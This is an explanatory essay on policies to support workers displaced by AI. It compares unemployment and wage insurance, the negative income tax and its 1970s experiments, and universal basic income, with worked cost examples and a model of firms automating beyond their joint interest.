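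Steven Davis and von Wachter later estimated the earnings that American men lost over 20 years when they were laid off after at least three years at their firm. In present value, the loss averaged 1.4 years of their old earnings if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. On a salary of $60,000, that is $84,000 or $168,000. Workers with less time at their employer usually lose less.

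Antoine Bertheau and colleagues applied the same method to seven European countries and found that workers who lost their jobs had the smallest earnings losses in Denmark and Sweden. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large, mainly because fewer people found work again. Denmark replaces up to 90% of earnings for up to two years, with a fairly low cap, so generous benefits are compatible with getting people back to work. But Denmark also spends heavily on training and makes it easy for firms to hire and fire, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these policies.

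Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at a lower wage. The United States has tried it on a small scale under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 could receive half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000 under the original rules. If the clerk were old enough and took a job at $42,000, she would get $9,000 a year and reach the limit after about 13 months.

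In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) linked Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions to Census records and compared workers on either side of the age limit for wage insurance. They found that eligibility raised employment by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points over the following two years, and total earnings by about $18,000 over four. The gains came mainly from people returning to work sooner, and they didn't end up in worse-paid jobs than they would otherwise have found. After counting extra taxes and savings on other benefits, Hyman and his colleagues conclude that the programme paid for itself.

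This is probably the most encouraging result for any policy aimed at displaced workers. But the workers studied were near 50 and had lost their jobs to trade, when most other workers weren't competing with them for new ones. In a large French experiment, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that job-search help for young graduates produced gains partly at the expense of other job seekers. If wage insurance covered millions of people at once, some of its effect on employment would probably disappear because they would be competing for the same jobs.

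Unemployment insurance and the usual kind of wage insurance pay nothing to people who take a pay cut but keep their jobs, such as the coders and writers in the model by Imas and colleagues.

### Proposals for AI

Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) proposed a national wage insurance programme when Americans were worried about white-collar jobs moving abroad, and they already gave technological change as one of the reasons for the programme. Litan returned to insuring displaced workers in autumn 2026 with *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which sets out details and costs for a scheme aimed at disruption from AI.

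Whether this kind of insurance is affordable depends mostly on how many people claim it. If a wage insurance scheme pays each claimant $10,000 in total, a million new claimants a year would cost $10 billion, or about $60 for each of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. Ten million would cost $100 billion, with fewer people working to pay for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends designing and piloting wage insurance now, along with applied training, as a policy that makes sense under competing forecasts. A pilot costs little and would show whether the earlier results hold for office workers before any larger commitment.

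Marinescu proposes a broader plan with two parts. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would temporarily give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The retraining and wage insurance encourage people to move into new work, which partly offsets the incentive to wait that longer benefits create. The second, a Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce across the economy, the government would increase the dividend until it provided a substantial income.

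The insurance is for a mild or moderate disruption, and the dividend is there in case of a decoupling. Setting up the dividend early puts the payment system in place before anyone depends on it. Voters may also agree to the dividend more readily while they don't know who will lose from AI.

One version would invest the tax revenue and pay out only the returns, but the dividend would be slow to expand. Paying about 260 million American adults even $10 a month costs about $31 billion a year, which requires a fund of around $780 billion at a 4% return. In an emergency, the government would have to pay people directly from taxes. Expanding the dividend therefore depends on a later Congress agreeing to a much higher tax, so only the payment system is ready in advance.

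Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues for helping workers now despite uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses. In its paper on UI, Equitable Growth favours higher benefits, longer durations and easier eligibility. It also suggests reconnecting UI with the Employment Service, a New Deal agency that matched job seekers with vacancies. It thinks these reforms are worth making however AI affects jobs, but that they would not be enough if workers across whole sectors lost their jobs.

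*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. The idea has a working precedent in Denmark, where unemployment insurance funds have long had close links to unions. Unions might help more people claim benefits, though few American workers now belong to one.

### Does it matter whether AI caused the layoff?

A programme for people displaced by AI needs a way to identify them. Trade Adjustment Assistance needed to do the same for workers displaced by trade. Workers or their representatives filed a petition, and the Labor Department decided whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. The programme reached only a small fraction of the people trade had harmed, partly because Congress limited its funding.

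A programme for job loss from AI could base eligibility on whether the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer has recently invested in it. That would cover some cases, but it would exclude the clerk if her employer used no AI and closed because it lost its customers to a rival that did, even though AI caused her job loss. It might also cover workers laid off because of poor sales if their company had recently bought a chatbot.

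The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes separate aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." It notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, but demand for radiologists has since grown. A subsidy designed for them would have gone to the wrong people. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also recommends protecting people who lose a job for any reason. Brookings has proposed a Universal Adjustment Benefit that would give every displaced worker career counselling, access to training and income support while they train.

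A special programme for workers displaced by AI would cost less than raising benefits for everyone, and it may seem fair to compensate people harmed by a technology that the government has chosen to allow. But workers have the same living expenses whether they lost their jobs to AI or to a recession. The government can also link the funding to AI without testing why each worker lost her job. AI Frontiers, for example, suggests that companies making heavy use of AI should contribute more to the insurance fund, though it acknowledges that this might discourage smaller firms from adopting the technology.

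### Hard cases

Longer benefits or a higher replacement rate do not help a graduate who has never been hired, because unemployment benefits replace a share of past wages and the graduate has none. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that millions of people affected by AI could be excluded in similar ways, including people returning to work after a break.

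In Denmark, new graduates who join an unemployment insurance fund around the time they finish their studies can claim a reduced benefit for up to a year. The amount doesn't depend on a previous salary, so this part of the system works more like a temporary income guarantee than like insurance.

Freelancers have earnings, but usually no employer pays into the fund for them. A translator who loses half her clients to AI may not count as unemployed. AI Frontiers proposes requiring independent contractors to join and pay contributions with their quarterly taxes. This would solve the funding problem, but an insurer would still have to decide when a freelancer has lost her job. It could compare her income with the previous year's, but it would have trouble telling a lack of clients from a decision to work less.

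UI works as intended for someone whose occupation has disappeared, but it ends too soon. The Argument cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on American telephone operators. When exchanges became automatic, women already working as operators suffered, while younger women found work in other occupations. A 45-year-old operator needed time to learn a new trade and probably help with lower pay afterwards, so six months of benefits would have covered only the beginning. The younger women's experience gives some reason for optimism about today's graduates, if other entry-level jobs appear for them.

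Large job losses would require a high payroll tax to fund benefits. Suppose benefits replace half of the old wage. If 2% of the workforce is claiming, a tax of about 1% on everyone else's wages covers the cost. The tax rises to 5.6% if 10% is claiming, and to 21% if 30% is. If the people still in work have also taken a 20% pay cut, that last figure rises to 27%. A tax this high makes human workers more expensive just when employers are deciding whether to replace them with AI.

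In a decoupling, the fund would need a source of money other than payroll taxes. *Position* (Irwin, 2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that providers use to measure and charge for AI use. Congress could also pay for benefits out of general revenue. Either would keep the fund solvent for longer, but benefits would still end after 26 weeks, even for people who never find another job.

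### Starting from what exists

Defenders of UI can accept most of this and still want to start with it. UI already operates in all 50 states, as The Argument points out, and it responds to job losses without anyone having to predict which occupations AI will affect. A universal basic income would need a new budget and administrative systems, and its designers would still have to decide who is eligible.

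The pandemic showed that Congress can greatly expand UI, but that states struggle to administer the expansion. In 2020 Congress created temporary benefits for freelancers and others whom the states had never insured, and it added $600 a week to everyone's payment. It chose a flat amount partly because many state computer systems couldn't calculate a higher percentage of each person's wage. The clerk would have received $1,177 a week, slightly more than she earned at work. Many people waited months for their money, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

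A sensible reform would fix these problems before the next emergency. States could update their computer systems, Congress could set a national minimum benefit, and extensions could continue for as long as unemployment stays high. These changes would help in an ordinary recession, so little of the money would be wasted if AI caused only mild disruption. In the moderate scenario, the country would also need wage insurance and some support for people without a work history.

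A reader of The Argument wrote that this process could end in a basic income. If AI can do every job, it makes no sense to require people to apply for one or to stop paying them after six months. Without those rules, however, support for the rest of someone's life would depend on how their last job happened to end, so the government would have to drop that condition too. The objection is convincing for a decoupling, but it isn't a reason against repairing UI now, when most people who lose a job still find another.

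## The negative income tax

A state only needs to know someone's current income to pay them a negative income tax (NIT), whereas unemployment insurance (UI) requires it to establish what they used to earn and why their job ended. A laid-off clerk, a graduate nobody has hired and a translator who has lost her clients would all qualify for an NIT on the same terms.

The economist Milton Friedman developed the negative income tax in the early 1940s, but it only became widely known twenty years later, according to *Welfare without the Welfare State* (Zamora Vargas, 2022). In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) proposed adding it to the American income tax, which then exempted the first $600 of each person's income. Someone with $700 paid tax on the extra $100. Under Friedman's proposal, someone with $500 would receive part of the $100 shortfall, perhaps half. At that rate, a person with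 no income would receive $300, and nobody's income could fall below that amount.

Milton Friedman wanted a negative income tax to give people money because they were poor, whatever their age or occupation, and to replace the "rag bag" of existing programmes.

### How the payment changes with income

The formula is

payment = G − t × income

A negative income tax pays a guarantee, G, to someone with no other income. The government cuts the payment by a fixed share of each extra dollar of income, called the withdrawal rate, t. The payment reaches zero at the break-even point, where income equals G / t.

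A negative income tax might guarantee $12,000 a year, about three quarters of the American poverty line for a single person, with a withdrawal rate of 50%. Someone who earns nothing gets the full $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 loses $5,000 of the guarantee and gets $7,000, for a total income of $17,000. The payment falls to zero at earnings of $24,000. A government could stop the formula there and apply the ordinary income tax to earnings above that level. If it applied the 50% rate at all incomes instead, the payment to someone who earns $60,000 would be minus $18,000, so they would pay $18,000 in tax and keep $42,000.

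### A basic income with the same result

Now suppose the government pays everyone a UBI of $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 50%.

| Earnings | NIT payment (+) or tax (−) | UBI | Tax under the UBI | Net income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | +$7,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $17,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| $60,000 | −$18,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 |

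The net incomes match at every level of earnings, not just these four. Someone who earns Y ends up with Y + (G − tY) under the NIT and Y + G − tY under the UBI. People also keep the same share of each extra dollar they earn, so the incentive to work is the same. The result depends on the tax rates matching. If people pay only 25% on earnings above $24,000 under the NIT, the tax that funds the UBI must also drop to 25% above that level.

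*Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* starts from a comparison by the economist Gregory Mankiw, who calls the difference between the two policies "only a matter of framing." He is right about net incomes, but the policies still differ in several practical ways.

The most visible difference is the gross budget. For the four people in the table, the NIT pays out $19,000 and collects $18,000, while the UBI pays out $48,000 and collects $47,000. Each needs $1,000 from elsewhere, but the UBI looks two and a half times as big. Harvey's *The Relative Cost of a Universal Basic Income* makes the same comparison for the United States in 2002, with both schemes generous enough to end official poverty. Government spending would have risen by $1.69 trillion under the UBI and by $826 billion under the NIT. The Niskanen Center's *Universal Basic Income Is Just a Negative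 Income Tax* argues that politicians balk at the larger number and that advocates would do better to quote the smaller one.

The Aiyagari paper also finds that an NIT costing 2.3% of GDP can achieve about the same average welfare as a UBI by withdrawing the payment quickly as income rises. This reduces actual spending, not just the quoted cost, because people just above the bottom of the income distribution get less.

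A UBI and an NIT also differ in timing, which is harder to dismiss as framing. The government can pay a UBI every month without knowing what the recipient earns, and collect the tax later. With an NIT, it has to know someone's income before it can calculate the payment. *Basic Income and Negative Income Tax* (2014), a simulation using the Finnish system, notes that governments generally calculate taxes by the year but pay benefits by the month or even the day. Two schemes that are identical on paper can therefore give different results.

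Recipients of an NIT also have to report their income, and some people who qualify won't. In *The negative income tax*, Moffitt (1981) put take-up of existing American programmes at from about 20% for one kind of family aid to 90% for another, with food stamps at around 50%. Friedman hoped that running the NIT through the tax system would make claiming it less shameful. It might, but receiving a UBI doesn't mark anyone out as poor, because everyone gets it.

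### High guarantee, low withdrawal rate, low cost

A government designing an NIT can have any two of these, but not all three: a guarantee that people can live on, a withdrawal rate that makes work worthwhile, and a modest total cost. The table shows how different settings affect the same four people, assuming they don't change how much they work.

| Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Break-even point | Total payments to the four |
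|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 50% | $24,000 | $19,000 |
| $12,000 | 25% | $48,000 | $27,500 |
| $12,000 | 100% | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| $18,000 | 50% | $36,000 | $37,000 |
| $6,000 | 25% | $24,000 | $9,500 |

Raising the guarantee by half nearly doubles the cost, because everyone who already qualified gets more and people with middle incomes start to qualify. A 100% withdrawal rate keeps the cost low, but someone who goes from no work to a $10,000 job ends up with no more income.

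Friedman resolved the conflict by keeping the guarantee low. He later suggested $3,600 a year in 1978 dollars for a family of four, a little over half the poverty line. He and Rose Friedman accepted that some families would be worse off than under existing welfare.

Lowering the withdrawal rate may not lead people to work more overall, as Moffitt (2003) explains in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*. When the rate falls from 100% to 50%, people who weren't working have a reason to start. But someone earning $20,000, who used to be above the break-even point, now gets $2,000 and loses 50 cents of every further dollar, so they may work less. In Moffitt's simulations for single mothers, with the guarantee at the poverty line, the result depends heavily on how strongly people respond to money. If they respond weakly, lowering the rate from 100% to 50% shrinks the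 loss of work from 4.0 hours a week to 1.0. If they respond strongly, the loss shrinks only from 7.3 hours to 6.5, and a 75% rate reduces work by more than either.

Withdrawal rates also add up across programmes. A family that loses 50 cents of NIT and 21 cents of another credit for each dollar earned keeps 29 cents, before any other tax. President Nixon proposed a version of the NIT, the Family Assistance Plan, in 1969. Friedman's main complaint was that withdrawal rates would add up in this way, because the plan would be added to existing programmes instead of replacing them. The plan failed in the Senate.

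One way to ease the conflict is to pay a higher guarantee only to people who are easy to identify as needy, such as those in poor health. George Akerlof showed in 1978 that this "tagging" can work better than a uniform NIT if the tag is accurate enough. A tag for job loss from AI probably wouldn't be accurate enough, because a state would have to decide whom AI has made unemployable, which is at least as hard as deciding whose layoff AI caused.

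### The tax credit that stops when the job does

The United States already has a program similar to an NIT, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). It tops up low earnings through the tax system, and the government pays out any part of the credit that exceeds the tax a family owes. But a family with no earnings gets no credit, and the credit rises with earnings before it falls.

In 2001, the earned income tax credit paid a family with two or more children 40 cents for each dollar earned up to $10,020, for a maximum of $4,008. The credit stayed at that level until income reached $13,090, then shrank by about 21 cents per additional dollar and ended at $32,121. The amounts have risen since, but the structure is the same. If a mother of two earned $10,020 that year and then lost her job and was out of work for all of the next, her credit would have fallen from $4,008 to nothing, whereas her payment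 under a negative income tax would have risen.

This makes the EITC good at encouraging people to take low-paid jobs but nearly useless when there are no jobs. By 2000 it cost $26 billion, compared with $14 billion for cash welfare. Moffitt calls the two together an effective NIT on a scale beyond anything Friedman imagined, though with a guarantee far below the poverty line. Congress could turn the EITC into a real NIT by paying the maximum credit to people with no earnings, but that would remove the reward for starting work, which won the credit much of its support.

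### The experiments

Between 1968 and 1982, the United States and Canada tested the NIT in five large experiments. The American ones began under the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. According to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024), their main purpose was to find out how much less people would work if they had a guaranteed income.

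| Place | Main period | Size | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,300 | Couples, mostly in cities |
| Rural North Carolina and Iowa | 1970–72 | 800 | Couples |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970–78 | 4,800 | Couples and single parents |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,800 | Black couples and single mothers |
| Manitoba | 1974–78 | 821 couples in Winnipeg, plus others | Couples, single parents and single adults |

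The researchers randomly assigned low-income families either to a control group or to one of several NIT plans with different guarantees and withdrawal rates. On average, the American plans had a guarantee near the poverty line and a withdrawal rate of about 50%. Most families received payments for three years and knew from the start when the payments would end.

Moffitt's 1981 article compares the early results. Husbands worked 1% to 8% fewer hours than those in the control groups. The estimates for wives ranged from almost no change to a drop of 55%, a figure he thought might be a fluke. Single mothers worked 12% less in Seattle and Denver and 28% less in Gary.

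Most husbands didn't change how much they worked, and those who did mostly spent longer between jobs rather than cutting their hours a little. In Gary, steelmakers laid off many workers early in the experiment, and families with the NIT went back to work more slowly than the control group as the economy recovered. Moffitt thought they were probably using the payments as unemployment insurance. None of the other experiments came as close to a wave of displacement, and the result suggests that an NIT would give people more time to look for work. But Moffitt found no sign in the data that the extra time led to higher earnings.

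Some of the apparent drop in work came from families under-reporting their earnings. Families on the NIT lost about 50 cents of benefit for each dollar of earnings they reported, so they had a reason to hide some of their earnings. When researchers allowed for this in Gary, the estimated drop in work among single mothers fell from 28% to about 9%. A later check in Seattle and Denver also found that under-reporting had affected the results. A permanent NIT would face the same problem, and the government would lose money by overpaying benefits.

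For decades, reviewers concluded that the effects on work were modest and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reject that view for couples. They found that the original analysis in New Jersey had dropped about half of the families. In Manitoba, the government closed the project without paying for any analysis. Much of the data stayed on paper in an archive until Riddell and Riddell digitized it, which raised the number of couples in the data by 65%.

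Riddell and Riddell also found that random assignment had failed in Seattle and Gary, where families on the NIT differed from the control group before payments began. In Seattle, the whole control group joined in December 1970, but half of the NIT group joined between August and October 1971, after the collapse of Boeing's business had pushed local unemployment to about 14%. They therefore relied on the other three sites. The table shows their estimates of how much the NIT reduced work.

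| Site | Women's hours | Women's employment | Men's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 36% (86 a year) | 32% | No clear change |
| Denver | 21% (101 a year) | 22% | 10% (173 a year) |
| Manitoba | 26% (144 a year) | 17% | 8% (123 a year) |

These effects are large, especially for women, and are hard to attribute to one badly run site. The New Jersey percentages make the effect look larger than it was because few wives there had jobs to begin with. Women's decisions about work have become much less sensitive to pay and family income since the 1970s, so the same NIT would probably reduce their hours by less today. Riddell and Riddell caution that this sensitivity may have fallen less among the low-income families an NIT would reach.

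Single mothers already on welfare are an important exception. Riddell and Riddell (2024) found that in Denver and Manitoba they worked more under the NIT. The main American welfare programme at the time cut benefits by 67 cents for each dollar earned, before deductions for the costs of working, so many of these women kept more of what they earned under an NIT. Whether an NIT encourages or discourages work depends partly on what it replaces.

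### Divorce, and the benefits nobody looked for

The most politically damaging finding came from Seattle and Denver, where researchers reported that the NIT had sharply increased the rate at which couples separated, perhaps because a wife with a guaranteed income could afford to leave. The finding turned important members of Congress against the NIT.

The finding of a large increase in family breakup didn't hold up well. The papers in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, from a 1986 conference, found no consistent support for it. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Riddell and Riddell analysed the two cities separately and found an increase of 7 percentage points in Seattle, where random assignment had failed, and no statistically significant increase in Denver. In Manitoba, the effect was close to zero. The Denver estimate can't rule out a small rise,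 but there is now little reason to expect a large one.

*The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) regards the focus on work as a mistake, since the policy was meant to make poor people better off. The Manitoba records contain some evidence on whether it did. About two years in, the share of people satisfied with their marriage was higher in the NIT group than in the control group, by 12 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Men and women in the NIT group were also slightly more likely to say they were happy, and women were much more likely to be satisfied with how much their husbands did around the house. If people work less and their home life improves, some of the lost hours should count as a benefit.

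### What three years of payments can't show

A three-year payment could overstate or understate the effect of a permanent one on work. People may take time off while the payments last, but few would give up a career for an income that stops in three years. According to Moffitt, families in Seattle and Denver with a five-year guarantee cut their work substantially more than those with a three-year guarantee. This suggests that the short trials understated the effect, although the unusually generous guarantees there may explain part of the difference.

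The trials also spread a few hundred or a few thousand families across large labour markets. Employers had no reason to change what they paid, and neighbours who weren't in the experiment kept working as before. No one's taxes rose to pay for the experiments, either. A national NIT might push wages up, if workers can afford to turn down bad jobs, or down, if employers count on the government to make up low pay.

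The one partial exception was in Manitoba, where every low-income family in the small town of Dauphin was eligible. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner later estimated that the share of people working there fell by about 11 percentage points, and they attributed almost a third of the fall to the whole community being eligible. But Dauphin had no randomly chosen control group, and the scheme was still temporary.

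Even a perfect trial in the 1970s could not have measured how people behave when jobs are permanently scarce. In that situation, as with UI, lost hours of work would matter less than whether the payments are large enough.

### Would it adjust by itself?

The best argument for an NIT under uncertainty is that payments adjust automatically, rising in the same year that earnings fall and shrinking when earnings recover. Congress doesn't have to notice a crisis or agree on its cause. Unlike UI, an NIT also covers pay cuts. A worker whose pay drops from $24,000 to $14,000 without losing the job would receive $5,000. This adaptability helps explain why *Economic Policy for AGI* makes an NIT the central policy in its least-regret strategy.

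The argument is weaker for people further up the income scale. The payroll clerk on $60,000 who loses her job gets $12,000 a year from the NIT, a fifth of her old pay. If her salary fell to $42,000 instead, she would get nothing. In a state that replaces half her wage, UI would pay her $15,000 over six months. To match that replacement rate, the NIT would need a guarantee of $30,000, and at a 50% withdrawal rate its break-even point would be $60,000. About half of American workers, or more, would then receive payments.

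She might not even get the $12,000, because tax authorities usually assess couples together. If her husband earns $60,000 and a couple's guarantee is $24,000, their break-even point is $48,000, so they receive nothing although they have lost half their income. Assessing people individually would fix this, but the government would then pay $12,000 a year to the non-working spouses of millionaires.

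An NIT therefore works better as a floor under UI than as a replacement for it. In Florida, the clerk's UI benefit is $275 a week, or $14,300 a year at that rate. An NIT assessed on her current income would add about $93 a week. When the UI ran out after 12 weeks, her income would fall to $231 a week instead of to zero.

### Income assessed a year late

All of this assumes that the government knows the clerk's income as soon as it changes. Suppose instead that it uses annual tax returns, and that she loses her job at the end of June 2027 and is out of work until January 2029, when she returns to a $60,000 salary. Ignoring UI, she gets nothing for 2027 because the $30,000 she earned that year is above the break-even point. She is owed $12,000 for 2028, but it arrives in the spring of 2029, when she is back at work, so she receives no payments during her 18 months of unemployment. With monthly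 assessment, she would have received $1,000 a month from July 2027, or $18,000 in all.

Paying people in advance based on estimated income creates a different problem, which is overpayment. When Britain did this with tax credits in 2003, it overpaid families by roughly £2 billion in the first year and then had to ask many of them for the money back.

Universal Credit, the British benefit that replaced those tax credits, is assessed monthly. Employers report wages to the tax authority each time they pay someone, and the benefit falls by 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home pay, after an allowance for some claimants. It is the nearest thing to a working NIT in a large country, but it has conditions. Most claimants without a job must look for one, and anyone with more than £16,000 in savings is excluded, which would rule out many people who have just lost a good salary. New claimants usually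 wait about five weeks for their first payment, though they can borrow against it.

Monthly assessment also has faults. Someone paid every four weeks gets two paychecks in one assessment month each year, and their benefit drops as if they had received a raise. A builder who earns $60,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would collect $6,000 from a monthly version of the example NIT and nothing from an annual one. These faults are tolerable compared with paying people after they have run out of money. But American employers report individual wages to the states only every three months. A monthly reporting system would take years to build and would also speed up UI claims, so it is worth starting before anyone has decided to adopt an NIT.

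### When most people are at the guarantee

An NIT would pay out even in the mild scenario, because some people have low incomes even in good years. Harvey's version would have cost about 7.5% of American output in 2002, without any job loss from AI. People who want to reduce poverty anyway will consider much of that spending worthwhile, but others will see it as paying for insurance they didn't need.

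An NIT works best in the moderate scenario, because many people have lost income and most still pay tax. But the government's budget worsens quickly as people lose their jobs. Under the 50% version, 100 people who each earn $60,000 would each pay $18,000. Each job loss among them costs the government $30,000, because it loses $18,000 in tax and pays out $12,000. Once 60 have lost their jobs, the other 40 pay $720,000 and the 60 receive $720,000, so nothing is left for schools or hospitals.

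In a decoupling, the government would have to raise most of the money from capital. Paying $12,000 to each of the roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion, which is about a tenth of current output and would be a smaller share if output had grown. The NIT would then effectively be a UBI, with no advantage of a smaller gross budget, because few people would have enough income for the government to reduce their payments.

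The formula adjusts payments to each person's income, but the guarantee stays fixed. If output doubles while the guarantee stays at $12,000, people who depend on it fall further behind everyone else each year. A law could tie the guarantee to output per person, but voters would still have to defend that law against the people whose taxes fund the guarantee.

Friedman thought the main danger of an NIT was that a majority would use it to tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and he saw no protection against this except voters' self-restraint. In a decoupling, an NIT would have to support a majority with taxes paid by a minority. Recipients would have votes but little economic power, because employers would no longer need most of them. They would depend on the owners of capital not using their wealth to get the guarantee cut.

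## Universal basic income and the charge that it is a blunt instrument

Critics often call a universal basic income (UBI) a blunt way to deal with job loss, but they mean several different things. Most of the money goes to people who have lost nothing, and the payment is small beside a lost salary. It doesn't vary with where people live, when their income falls or how much they need. A UBI gives employers no reason to automate less, and it replaces income without replacing work or influence.

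### Paying people who lost nothing

The United States has 260 to 270 million adults. At the higher figure, a UBI of $1,000 a month would cost 270 million × $12,000, or about $3.2 trillion a year. If AI displaced 10 million workers who each earned $60,000 a year, replacing 60% of their wages would cost 10 million × $36,000, or $360 billion a year, a ninth as much. The UBI would give each displaced worker only $12,000 a year, or 20% of the old wage, and less than 4% of its budget would go to these workers.

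A UBI that replaced 60% of displaced workers' wages would cost $9.7 trillion, close to a third of American output. Spreading the $360 billion over all adults instead would give each $111 a month.

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, bases much of his case against UBI in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* on cost comparisons. He estimates that the UBI Andrew Yang proposed as a presidential candidate would cost over $3 trillion a year, and a later plan by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about $3.6 trillion. He argues that for roughly $1 trillion less, the country could fund or subsidise 20 million jobs serving other people at $75,000 each, or $1.5 trillion in total. He says the same budget could also pay for child allowances and wage bonuses of $10,000, and for wage insurance or training for 50 million people a year.

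Sperling uses the gross cost of a UBI, which is misleading because taxes recover much of the payment from people who don't need it. The table shows ten adults with an average income of $60,000. A new 20% tax on all their other income pays for the UBI.

| People | Other income (each) | UBI | New tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
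| 3 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $150,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |

The government pays out $120,000, but only $36,000 moves from one person to another. If the same proportion held nationally, the $3.2 trillion programme would redistribute about $970 billion. That is almost three times the cost of replacing 60% of the displaced workers' wages, but much of the difference goes to people who were poor before AI displaced anyone.

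The tax still does some harm, whatever the net figure, because everyone in the table loses 20 cents of each dollar they earn, on top of existing taxes. Sperling's plan should also be judged by its net figure, since people in the new jobs would pay tax on their wages.

### Too little, and at the wrong time

Although a UBI's net cost is low, it replaces only a small part of a good salary. As long as the payroll clerk from the earlier examples earns $60,000, her new tax cancels out her UBI. After she is laid off, the UBI works like insurance that replaces 20% of her salary with no time limit.

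Whether that is better than ordinary unemployment insurance (UI) depends on how long she is out of work. In a state that replaces half her wage for 26 weeks, UI pays her $15,000 in six months, and the UBI takes 15 months to pay as much. In Florida, where she can receive at most $3,300 from UI, the UBI pays more in total by the fourth month. Replacing UI with a UBI would therefore leave most displaced workers worse off in the mild scenario but benefit people who never return to comparable work. Keeping both would avoid this trade-off but cost more.

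A flat national payment also covers less of the rent in San Jose than in rural Ohio. A couple sharing an apartment gets $24,000, while a single mother of two gets $12,000 unless the scheme includes payments for children. Supplements can reduce these faults fairly easily, but each one brings back some of the rules that a UBI is supposed to do without.

Timing is harder to fix. The clerk gets the same $1,000 in the month she loses her job as in months when nothing has gone wrong. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) draws on more than 250 American cash pilots and argues that money matters most at life transitions, including job loss. The organisation campaigns for cash payments, but its finding also gives critics a reason to prefer a larger payment when a job ends.

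Evidence from poorer countries also suggests that the timing of payments matters. At a panel that Asterisk Magazine co-hosted in October 2025, Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, described its long-running trial in western Kenya. Some communities received one or two years' income at once, and others received the same total in monthly instalments. He said that people with the lump sum did better on basically every measure, because they invested it. The advantage may be smaller in the United States, where an unemployed person may have fewer good investments available than a Kenyan farmer.

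### Why the layoffs would continue

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines whether UBI would change employers' behaviour. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages. But the workers it lays off have less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on its competitors.

At a wage of $60,000, their illustrative settings mean that each of seven identical firms can have AI do a job for $18,000, saving $42,000. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of their old pay from a new job or benefits, and so loses $42,000. The worker would have spent half of that, $21,000, on the industry's products. The seven firms share the market equally, so the firm that laid the worker off loses $3,000 in sales and the other six lose $18,000 between them.

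Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into the next job rises steadily from nothing, for the easiest, to $60,000 for the hardest. A firm keeps automating until this cost uses up its remaining gain:

share of jobs each firm automates = (42,000 − 3,000) / 60,000 = 65%

share that would maximise the firms' combined profit = (42,000 − 21,000) / 60,000 = 35%

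In general, the two shares are (s − ℓ/N)/k and (s − ℓ)/k, where s is the saving per job, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per layoff, N is the number of firms and k is how quickly automation gets harder. All seven firms would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. But a firm that held back alone would give up the savings and still lose sales because of its competitors' layoffs, so they all go to 65% even though they can foresee the result.

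Adding a UBI of $12,000 raises spending by the same amount whether or not a particular firm automates, so nothing in the first formula changes. Displaced workers are better off, but firms still automate 65% of the jobs. A tax of $18,000 on each automated job, equal to the sales that other firms lose from each layoff, would reduce the share to 35%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas contrast UBI with payments aimed at displaced workers, such as wage insurance, which narrow the gap between the share firms automate and the share that would be best for them together, without necessarily slowing automation. If these payments raise the share of lost pay that workers recover from 30% to 60%, each layoff costs the industry $12,000 in sales instead of $21,000. The share that is best for the firms together rises to 50%, and the share they actually automate rises slightly, to 67%. UBI's failure to restrain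 employers is therefore a reason to consider a tax on automation, not to prefer unemployment insurance.

The basic model covers one industry over one period, with fixed wages and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that firms still usually automate too much, though the excess shrinks if wages can fall or owners spend more. If new firms can enter, UBI may even increase the excess, because higher sales attract competitors and each firm then bears a smaller part of the damage. With 14 firms instead of seven, each would automate 67.5% of its jobs. But if displaced workers find comparable work quickly enough, the whole effect may be too small to detect.

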